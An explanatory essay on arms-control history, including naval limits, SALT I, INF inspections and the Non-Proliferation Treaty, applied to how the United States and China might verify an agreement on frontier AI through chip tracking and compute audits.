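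Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch quickly to bombers. Inspection could solve this problem. After the First World War, the Allies supervised German disarmament closely enough to satisfy even the French, who wanted similar inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces.

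Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain most wanted to hide this from France, which it had promised to defend against a German attack. Ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the state of British defences. The United States had a more conventional worry, that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

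Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence that states limited battleships because the ships were offensive weapons, and found little in conference transcripts or in the internal papers of the British cabinet and the US Navy. Each government tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

### The missile freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze American and Soviet missiles and bombers at their existing levels, with extensive inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union refused, partly because of the inspections and partly because a freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. American officials privately did not want the inspections either, since Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed.

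A similar agreement succeeded in 1972, when the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to limits on missile forces. By then the United States thought its satellites could check Soviet compliance, and it dropped its demand for inspections. Satellites could see silos and submarines more reliably than the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers rather than the number of missiles.

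Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains part of this differently. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its military missiles, so even a clear photograph did not show what a rocket was for. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, while military missiles stood in hardened silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart, which they attributed to differences in the rockets and launch facilities. The two explanations are compatible, because a satellite is useful only if analysts can recognise what it photographs.

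Neither explanation requires the superpowers to have become more afraid. The Cuban Missile Crisis was much fresher in 1964, when the talks failed, than in 1972. Fear from the crisis may still have strengthened their wish for a deal for years afterwards. The Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers by the 1970s, which made equal limits easier to accept.

### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

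The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles and lasted until 2019. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because the missiles were small and sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, which broke off in late 1983, the United States asked for inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union believed their real purpose was to study its other weapons.

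American officials later realised that under the same rule, Soviet inspectors could have asked to see American factories that worked on stealth technology and radar. Some called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would in principle have let the inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

Checking compliance was also technically difficult because one Soviet factory produced both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. Opening every missile to check it would have exposed the design of the permitted one. American engineers instead developed a scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the closed canister and revealed little else. In late 1983, the Pentagon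 had asked a national laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates, and work on specific designs began in 1986. The Soviet side remained nervous even after the treaty took effect and complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres too large.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what inspectors would find. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Akhromeev, warned that foreigners would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets, and that inspections would help Gorbachev oversee his generals. By April 1987 Gorbachev was proposing checks more intrusive than Washington would accept.

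The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of the gates of one factory on each side, along with short-notice visits to other listed sites. American officials knew that these inspections would not catch every violation but judged them good enough. Vaynman and Volpe note that the treaty also ended the inspections after a set period, which limited how much each side could learn about the other's forces.

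Both superpowers had reasons to fear these missiles in both rounds. The American Pershing 2 could reach Moscow within minutes, and the Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe. By the second round, the design of the inspections and the Soviet view of their drawbacks had changed. Of the cases that Coe and Vaynman study, this one supports their theory best, because the trade-off eased and a deal followed. They also note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending.

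### Agreement without trust

Better inspections do not explain why Gorbachev was willing to consider them when he came to power, or why Washington took him seriously. Vaynman's explanation is political upheaval in the rival state. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or unrest in the streets is enough, even if other governments do not believe the new leader is a reformer.

Doubt about what the other side will do can lead rivals to take a risk on an agreement with strict monitoring, but it can also lead friendly states to hedge. They may have managed with informal restraint while they expected each other to cooperate, but when one becomes less predictable, the other asks for a written agreement with modest exchanges of information.

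Invented numbers can illustrate when an agreement with a rival is worth the risk. Suppose a state gains 10 from the agreement if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 5, but they also cause a loss of 2 in money and exposed secrets.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
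| 90% | −17 | −5.5 | no agreement |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 | agreement with inspections |
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 | agreement without inspections |

Strict inspections are most useful when a state is unsure whether its rival will cheat. A state that trusts its rival prefers to do without inspectors, and one that is sure of being cheated won't sign at all. On this view, the INF Treaty, with its intrusive inspections, came out of that uncertainty. When Reagan's advisers met him in Miami in September 1987 to settle the remaining issues, verification was at the top of their list.

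A common view is that rivals must trust each other or feel less threatened before they can reach an agreement. Vaynman's theory differs most clearly when friendly states hedge, because an agreement then becomes more likely as the other side looks less reliable. The difference is smaller for rivals, since Vaynman thinks the perceived threat must still fall, but can stop well short of trust. A state that lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating from 90% to 50% sees less of a threat, even if it is far from trusting its rival.

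The INF Treaty cannot show whether uncertainty or a milder trade-off mattered more, because Gorbachev's arrival brought both. A better test would be a case where a country's leadership changed but inspections remained as dangerous as before. If the trade-off matters more, the new leadership should have made little difference.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Many technologies have both military and civilian uses, which complicates inspection in two ways. First, the military version can be hard to tell from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge the difficulty by physical appearance, by how similar the development and deployment of the two versions are, and by how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Second, when armed forces and the economy use a technology widely, an inspector who examines it can learn about many things outside the agreement.

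They assessed 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count as more than one case, for a total of 29.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones: no agreements |

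The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside nuclear facilities. These facilities are mostly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, which limited what else inspectors could learn. West Germany worried that inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but it did not fear for its military secrets and saw some advantage in proving to Moscow that it had no bomb.

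Widely used technologies whose military and peaceful uses are hard to tell apart fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. By then both military and commercial users depended on satellites, so the Reagan administration considered inspections too revealing. The one treaty in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

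Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, which could reveal a good deal about other weapons and products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but such rules would be of little use against a catastrophe that nobody survives.

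Coe and Vaynman's forecast is less decisive for a treaty on frontier AI than it sounds, because AI was not one of their cases and they left out technologies that only support other weapons. More importantly, a treaty that capped the size of training runs, the computations that produce AI models, would apply to military and civilian developers alike, so inspectors would need to know a run's size but not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar period, when the powers could have made armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost civilian vehicles as a result. A cap on training runs would mean giving up whatever medicine, science and business would have gained from larger models.

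### What inspectors could check in AI

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They assume that both countries are willing to sign but that either might use state resources to cheat.

| Task | What outsiders can observe | What needs access | State of the methods in late 2024 |
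|---|---|---|---|
| Locating AI chips | Chip production, large data centres | Counting chips, cameras, location signals | Physical inspection possible at once |
| Ruling out a large training run | Power use, as a rough clue | Activity records, samples of the work, limits on connections | Mostly years from use |
| Testing a model | Behaviour of public versions | The actual model, in a secure environment | Basic versions close, but weak against states |

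A large data centre, like a battleship, is slow to build and hard to hide. But developers can increasingly split one training run among many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips, which come from a few suppliers. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places. This would require no visits, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

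Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing how they are being used. Under one proposed method, which resembles an audit, a data centre records how it has used its chips and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. They then check whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a banned training run. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 6.5 million, the remaining 0.7 million are too few for a run that needs 3 million. However, ten such data centres would have 7 million unverified chip-hours in total, enough for two banned runs if they worked together.

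Inspectors could verify the record by repeating samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such centre exists yet. They could also restrict connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This method would require physical access, monitoring and minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would not need to see the developer's code.

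To test a model, inspectors have to be sure that it is the one the developer actually uses. Some chips can already run software in a protected area that neither side can read, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection would withstand a determined state. Even a secure test may be a poor one, and they consider the science of evaluating AI models immature. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help with all three tasks, and governments have long experience with both.

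The most sensitive secret in a data centre is the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training. An inspector of a battleship could report on its armour, but an inspector who copied the weights could give a rival the model itself. Training methods and data are also valuable, and the same chips may serve intelligence agencies or the armed forces. In Coe and Vaynman's model, careless inspection of weights would greatly improve the inspecting side's position and sharply lower the upper bound. They expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and play no part in national security. That condition becomes harder to meet as governments give frontier AI more military work.

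One way to handle this may be to build devices that, like the INF scanner, check one agreed fact and reveal as little else as possible. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and compare the chip's work with what the operator declared, without passing on the details. A neutral inspectorate could also help, though the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq would give any government a reason to doubt its neutrality.

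In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed were not ready and needed years of research. They thought that one version of the tamper-resistant processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Even if work had begun immediately, it might not have produced a tested design until late 2026, and the processor would still have had to be added to chips. They propose that, until such devices exist, more physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Governments could then reach an agreement sooner, but the trade-off would be at its most severe, because inspectors would have to see for themselves what a better instrument could have kept hidden.

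## Fear that the technology will spread to others

Rivals who cannot agree to limit their own arms may still agree to keep those arms from everyone else. Such an agreement requires less of them because each keeps what it already has. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Whether the United States and China could do something similar with dangerous AI depends partly on why the superpowers agreed, which historians and political scientists dispute.

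### From two drafts to one

Ireland, rather than either superpower, proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously approved a text based on it in 1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. At the time, the United States was helping the technology spread by supplying civilian nuclear facilities to other countries and giving NATO allies a share in handling American weapons. In 1960 a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe and found that US control over the weapons had become dangerously weak in places, as the historian Leopoldo Nuti recounts in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017).

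In a secret study of February 1963, the Pentagon warned President Kennedy that eight more countries might be able to build the bomb within ten years. Published accounts of the list differ, but they agree on China, West Germany, India, Israel, Japan and Sweden. A month later Kennedy said publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine Asterisk that many forecasters assumed the barriers were technological, so that a country able to build the bomb would eventually do so.

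China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. That test and the French tests set off a debate in Washington. *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) describes the options as preventing all further spread, limiting it to a few allies, or learning to live with many nuclear states. By 1968 the United States had settled on prevention. It had also abandoned the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries (Miller, 2015).

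The fleet mattered to Moscow because it might have brought West Germany closer to the bomb. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany. The diplomat thought a West German bomb would bring the danger of a third world war, while an Indian or Pakistani one would cause no serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. Moscow's fear that the bomb would spread was therefore largely a fear of its rivals, since the state it most wanted to keep from the bomb was an American ally.

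The United States submitted its first draft treaty in August 1965, ten months after the Chinese test, and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later. The two governments then had to agree on which existing arrangements NATO could keep, and the final wording left those arrangements in place. Alberque (2017) credits the treaty's success to that wording, which met the concerns of the superpowers, both alliances and the non-aligned countries. According to the Wilson Center's document guide, *Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the State Department's intelligence bureau had thought Soviet co-sponsorship unlikely, partly because of the international climate. But the two governments put forward identical drafts in August 1967, and they signed the treaty along with Britain on 1 July 1968.

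Fear that nuclear weapons would spread clearly came before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other things changed too. Both superpowers had new leaders by the end of 1964, and the Americans had dropped the plan that Moscow most disliked. Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany was much older than the treaty, so it explains why Moscow wanted a deal but not why it got one in 1968. The change in American policy explains the timing better.

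### Collusion, and what the other states received

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the NPT had to be both a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed an unequal treaty on everyone else, and a grand bargain, in which the other states gave up the bomb in return for benefits. Scholars have usually explained it as one or the other. In Coe and Vaynman's account, most states preferred a world without many nuclear powers and would comply willingly as long as others did. A few wanted the bomb regardless, so somebody had to coerce them. Neither superpower would do this without the other, because it would bear the whole burden while its rival took advantage.

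A hypothetical example shows how the two parts depend on each other. Suppose coercing one state takes 4 units of resources and a working treaty is worth 12 units to each superpower. If four states hold out, a superpower acting alone would need 16 units and wouldn't enforce the treaty, but two superpowers sharing the burden would need 8 each and would enforce it. If ten states hold out, each superpower would need 20 units even when sharing the burden, so neither would enforce it.

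Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' understanding collusion because the two reached it in private and at the expense of certain other states. They think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but that each saw advantages at the time in letting selected clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds when France and China became more troublesome allies after getting it. Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from negotiation documents and data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply.

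Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the explanation. He thinks that Moscow worried about Germany all along, and that trouble with China mainly made it more anxious to stabilise Europe. The superpowers' common interest in stopping a third party also tended to give way when one of them could use that party against the other. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for example, the United States needed Pakistan's help and set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue more generally in *A subtle call to greatness* that the division of the world between two superpowers gave hold-outs ways to evade pressure, and that the American campaign against proliferation grew much stronger after the Cold War.

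The other states gave up the bomb and in return kept access to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no deadline. Some of the most important benefits came from outside the treaty. As the Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains, many of these states could do without the bomb only if they were certain that "their" superpower would protect them from the other one. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb.

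Critics called the bargain unequal from the beginning. The General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. China considered the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign. France also stayed out but promised to behave as if it had joined, and both became parties in 1992. By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other, by Robichaud's count. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, many states without nuclear weapons feared that they were letting the nuclear states keep theirs forever.

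Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Coe and Vaynman infer from their theory that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread. However, comparing the forecast with the outcome exaggerates the effect, because the forecasters counted countries that could build the bomb, whether or not they had decided to. Robichaud considers the treaty weak in its early years and gives much of the credit to tighter export controls and superpower pressure on allies after India's 1974 test.

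### Did the superpowers have to be vulnerable first?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues claim the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable. They contrast the treaty with the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States then had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

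How well the dates fit depends on what "vulnerable" means. If it means that each side could do the other terrible harm, both leaders had reason to believe this by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The treaty came almost six years later, so vulnerability did not decide the timing. If it means roughly equal forces, the treaty came too early, because the Soviet Union was far behind in intercontinental missiles in 1961 and still catching up when it signed. Both superpowers had also supported the treaty's principle in the unanimous UN vote of 1961.

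Nuti defends a more gradual version of the claim, which fits the evidence better. As Soviet missile forces grew during the 1960s, a war in Europe became more likely to reach American cities, and sharing nuclear weapons with allies became riskier for Washington. This helps explain why the United States gave up the Multilateral Force. But we cannot conclude from one treaty that vulnerability was necessary, because fear of China and of many new nuclear states was also growing.

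### Terrorists, criminals and smaller states

The United States and China can already destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon contends that advanced AI will not change this but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If he is right, the new danger comes largely from third parties, and both governments should want to stop it. Boudreaux and colleagues, however, think an agreement is unlikely until the major powers develop a common understanding of what stability in AI would mean, as the superpowers had at least begun to do for nuclear weapons.

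At a British-hosted summit in 2023, the two governments and more than 20 others recognised the risk of intentional misuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). In September 2026 the two agreed on a dialogue in which they can discuss that risk, but neither step is binding.

American and Chinese interests overlap most on terrorists and criminals. A group that used AI to make a pathogen could start a pandemic in both countries, and neither government could easily use such a group against the other. Agreeing on smaller states is harder, because a government that Washington considers dangerous may be a customer or partner of Beijing, and vice versa. During the Cold War, Pakistan was similarly useful to the United States, and India to the Soviet Union. An agreement aimed at terrorists is therefore more plausible than one that also decides which states may have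 advanced AI. But a common interest does not guarantee cooperation. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute argues that the United States, Russia and China would all benefit from working together against nuclear proliferation, but that their cooperation has broken down in recent years.

### Open weights and distillation

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot take them back. Abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the copier doesn't need access to the weights and can work from abroad. The owner can block suspicious accounts, though a careful copier can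 use many accounts.

Both practices give the two countries a reason to cooperate, since a terrorist could use a published Chinese model against China or an American one against the United States. They also resemble the nuclear sharing of the 1950s. A company that publishes its weights gains users and influence abroad, and if only one country's companies stopped publishing, the other's models would replace theirs. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, each government would restrain its companies only if the other did too. Distillation may be done by a company in the rival country. If a Chinese company copied an American model this way, an American official would see it mainly as a Chinese gain, even if the same copy later helped criminals who threatened both countries.

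The decision rule given earlier shows how this could prevent an agreement. Suppose a pact against spread would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points and D is 100, so the expected harm averted is 3. Each government gives up 1, because it keeps its own models, and expects to lose another 1 from undetected cheating. Both accept, since the total loss of 2 is less than the harm averted. If open weights and distillation mean the pact would stop only a third of the spread, the harm averted falls to 1 and both refuse, although they fear terrorists as much as before.

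The NPT took more than four and a half years from the first American draft to entry into force. If an open model matched a dangerous ability of the best closed models within, say, six months, a treaty that governments began to negotiate only after seeing that ability would come far too late. Governments would therefore have to agree, before seeing the harm, on which abilities companies must not release in open models.

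### An "NPT for AI"

The most detailed proposal is the Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It focuses on chips, which are easier to control than model weights. An international agency would set safety standards and check whether each country enforced them, and members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that passed. Belfield compares this with Article III of the NPT, which makes IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

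He thinks chips would give members more power over outsiders than nuclear exports do. Several steps in making chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Buyers also cannot stockpile chips for long, because newer generations soon make them obsolete. Members would first register each chip and track its owners, then require features that reveal its location or limit its connections to other chips, and finally withhold new chips from countries outside the agreement. The rules would cover only about one chip in 400,000.

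Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to require large amounts of computing power. Better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it. The scheme would also do little about models that companies have already published, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Models could also be stolen. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the security level that the research organisation RAND considered likely to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees.

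A political obstacle is that the agreement would build on American export controls, which since October 2022 have aimed above all to keep advanced chips from China. Both superpowers were part of the NPT, whereas here the United States would be preventing spread to the country whose cooperation it needs. Belfield expects that the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. He argues that China would still be better off than under the export controls he describes, because it could earn access by meeting the standards. That would be an improvement, but Chinese leaders would have to believe that an agency run by American allies would ever agree that China had met the standards, and they might see the offer as a second Baruch Plan.

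American policy has not moved steadily towards such a system either. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to the National Institute for Public Policy.

Other researchers doubt that the nuclear model is useful at all. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that it raises false expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. Smaller states could also object to a club of chip producers, just as China objected to the NPT. To address this objection, Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe applications of AI with members, much as the IAEA supports civilian nuclear energy.

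An agreement modeled more closely on the NPT would treat the United States and China as equals and restrict everyone else. Each would have to give something up, as Washington gave up the Multilateral Force. The United States might relax its chip controls, and both governments might forbid their companies to publish the most dangerous models. In the example above, having to accept the controls as well as the pact might raise China's burden from 1 to 4 and lead it to refuse. Relaxing the controls would bring it back in, but the United States would then be helping its rival train better models. Giving up the Multilateral Force did not add to the Soviet arsenal, so Washington would be giving up more for an agreement than it did in the 1960s.

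## Why states that had refused a treaty later joined it

France and China rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 and joined it in 1992. The text had not changed, so a concession in the wording cannot explain why they joined. Nor can a growing fear of war, since the Cold War had just ended. South Africa (1991), Argentina (1995) and Brazil (1998) also joined when they had less to fear from their neighbours than before. Syria, by contrast, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, while the United States was threatening to bomb it.

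A state may join late because the external threat has fallen, because the treaty secures it an advantage, because of the disadvantages of staying outside, or because it is coerced. In the decision rule given earlier, a lower threat reduces L, the loss a party expects if a rival cheats. The other three reduce G, what the party gives up by joining. Coercion can push G below zero by making the harm from refusing greater than the value of the freedom to refuse.

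### France

In 1968 the French government objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminated against states without the bomb and confirmed the monopoly of those that had it. It said the urgent task was to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. Some French officials were less hostile in private. Jonathan Hunt's *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, published by the Wilson Center, describes a 1967 assessment by Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of the French Atomic Energy Commission. Perrin dismissed the opposition inside the government as an after-the-fact justification of France's own bomb. He worried more about a West German bomb, which would have threatened France's dominance in the European Communities. In 1968 France could have vetoed the UN Security Council resolution that accompanied the treaty, and perhaps caused the treaty to fail. It let the resolution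 pass, partly because it hoped the treaty would keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

France could thus enjoy a large benefit of the treaty without joining. Joining would not have required it to give up its weapons either. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* explains that the treaty recognises as a nuclear power any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and France had done so in 1960. France could therefore keep its arsenal when it joined in 1992, but it could have done the same in 1968, so this does not explain why it waited. At most, a government still building its forces had more reason to avoid the treaty's promise of disarmament talks than one that had finished.

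French practice moved closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty long before France joined. In 1976, after planned exports to South Africa and Pakistan had drawn foreign attention, the government set up a council of ministers to oversee nuclear exports. It still rejected full-scope safeguards, an American-backed rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, not only the imported ones. According to *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (Cabanel, 1992), the government feared that the rule would push developing countries to trade with one another, or with China, beyond anyone's control. France was also competing for reactor sales at the time.

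On 8 May 1991 the French government had still not decided whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. NonproArchive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023) summarises a British record of a conversation that day, in which the French options were to join at once or to put off the decision until 1994. France's isolation in the European Community was a concern, because the Community was moving towards a common foreign policy and every other member had already joined the treaty. On 3 June President Mitterrand announced that France would join.

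France's decision to join the NPT was part of an arms control plan that President Mitterrand presented after the Gulf War. The war is a more likely reason for the decision than the exposure of Iraq's secret work on a bomb, which Iraq had pursued while a party to the treaty. The war had already drawn attention to the spread of weapons, and President Bush had presented a plan for the Middle East five days before Mitterrand presented his. Inspectors found the most important evidence of Iraq's bomb program, its equipment for enriching uranium, only in late June, after Mitterrand had presented his plan.

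The French government did not mention any new fear when it explained its decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its written answer, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*, called the decision a logical next step after several years of French work against proliferation. Cabanel described accession as an "essentially political" gesture with limited effects on France. Mitterrand's plan kept France's existing conditions for taking part in nuclear disarmament. The more costly concession was commercial, because the full-scope safeguards France adopted in September 1991 ruled out new sales of sensitive nuclear items to India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba and Israel.

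Isolation in Europe seems to best explain when France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the Gulf War as the occasion. The end of the Cold War made joining easier. The idea of waiting until 1994 also suggests that French officials had in mind the 1995 conference, where the parties would decide how long the treaty should last.

### China

China objected more fiercely. In the 1970s it regarded the treaty as a superpower conspiracy to keep the bomb from other countries, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article by the Chinese state media outlet CGTN. China also complained that the nuclear powers had not promised to refrain from using their weapons against states that had none. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, adds that China saw itself as siding with the Third World against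 an American and Soviet monopoly.

Chinese policy began to shift in the 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping's modernisation programme needed more energy and China wanted American reactors. The United States demanded better behaviour on proliferation in return. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in January 1984. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China neither encouraged proliferation nor helped other countries to build nuclear weapons, although American intelligence had concluded in June 1983 that it had helped Pakistan. China made such pledges and accepted inspections of its exports because it wanted trade, but it still refused to sign the NPT. Signing would have been an open break with Mao's policies while Deng was trying to push through controversial reforms. In 1985 the US Congress attached conditions that left the reactor agreement dormant.

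In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and Western governments imposed sanctions. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros) places China's accession to the treaty within the diplomatic offensive that followed, when China wanted to repair its image and play a larger part in the world economy. The former ambassador Sha Zukang gave a broader explanation in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016). He recalled that China had played no part in negotiating the treaty and had lived for decades under sanctions and nuclear threats. Deng's opening to the world changed China's outlook, he said, and by the early 1990s the superpowers' agreements had made the trend towards disarmament clear. Sha was speaking 24 years after the accession and gave the wrong year for it, so his account is better evidence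 of the general mood than of the decision itself.

China announced in August 1991 that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, two months after France made the same announcement. If China had refused, it would have been the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Because the treaty did not limit the size of China's arsenal, the wish to avoid isolation could have been enough to persuade it to join.

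The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was a harder case, since it would restrict the development of new Chinese weapons. Gill and Medeiros describe how Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and how China's Central Asian neighbours protested. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. It signed the treaty that year despite deep reservations among its military scientists. Outside pressure was thus strong enough to get China to sign and stop testing, but has never been enough to get it to ratify.

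China's acceptance of the NPT was shallow at first. By Sha's account, his government decided just before the 1995 conference to support an extension of only 25 years, and he learned of this only when he reached New York. He talked his superiors out of it by arguing that the position would isolate China, since the sponsors of an indefinite extension already formed a majority and many were developing countries friendly to China. He also warned that a fixed term would encourage nuclear weapons to spread by giving other states a date by which to have their own ready.

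### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons on 10 July 1991. The threat on its borders had eased before it joined. In December 1988, Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and South Africa agreed to leave Namibia, while Soviet support for South Africa's opponents was fading. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built the devices.

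The main rival explanation is a change of regime. The Arms Control Association reports that observers saw South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear weapons as preparation for the end of apartheid. The white minority government made the decision three years before the first democratic election, but it may have expected a change of regime and not wanted its successors to inherit the bomb. The end of the Cold War makes both explanations more plausible, because it reduced the threat from outside and also weakened apartheid.

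At the 1995 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the South African foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, said that his country had disarmed and joined because it saw the treaty as a guarantee of its security. Du Preez (2026), who was a member of the South African delegation, quotes the speech in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. Nzo's party, the African National Congress, was in opposition when the previous government decided to join, so his statement is better evidence of why the new government stayed in the treaty than of why the old one joined. The new government was firmly committed to the treaty. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled colleagues who wanted a limited extension, and du Preez found no evidence that American pressure had persuaded him.

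Economic interest explains less of South Africa's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than changing threat perceptions do. President Bush lifted most American sanctions on the day South Africa joined, but the main legal conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid. Joining the treaty helped South Africa return to the world economy, but it was not a requirement.

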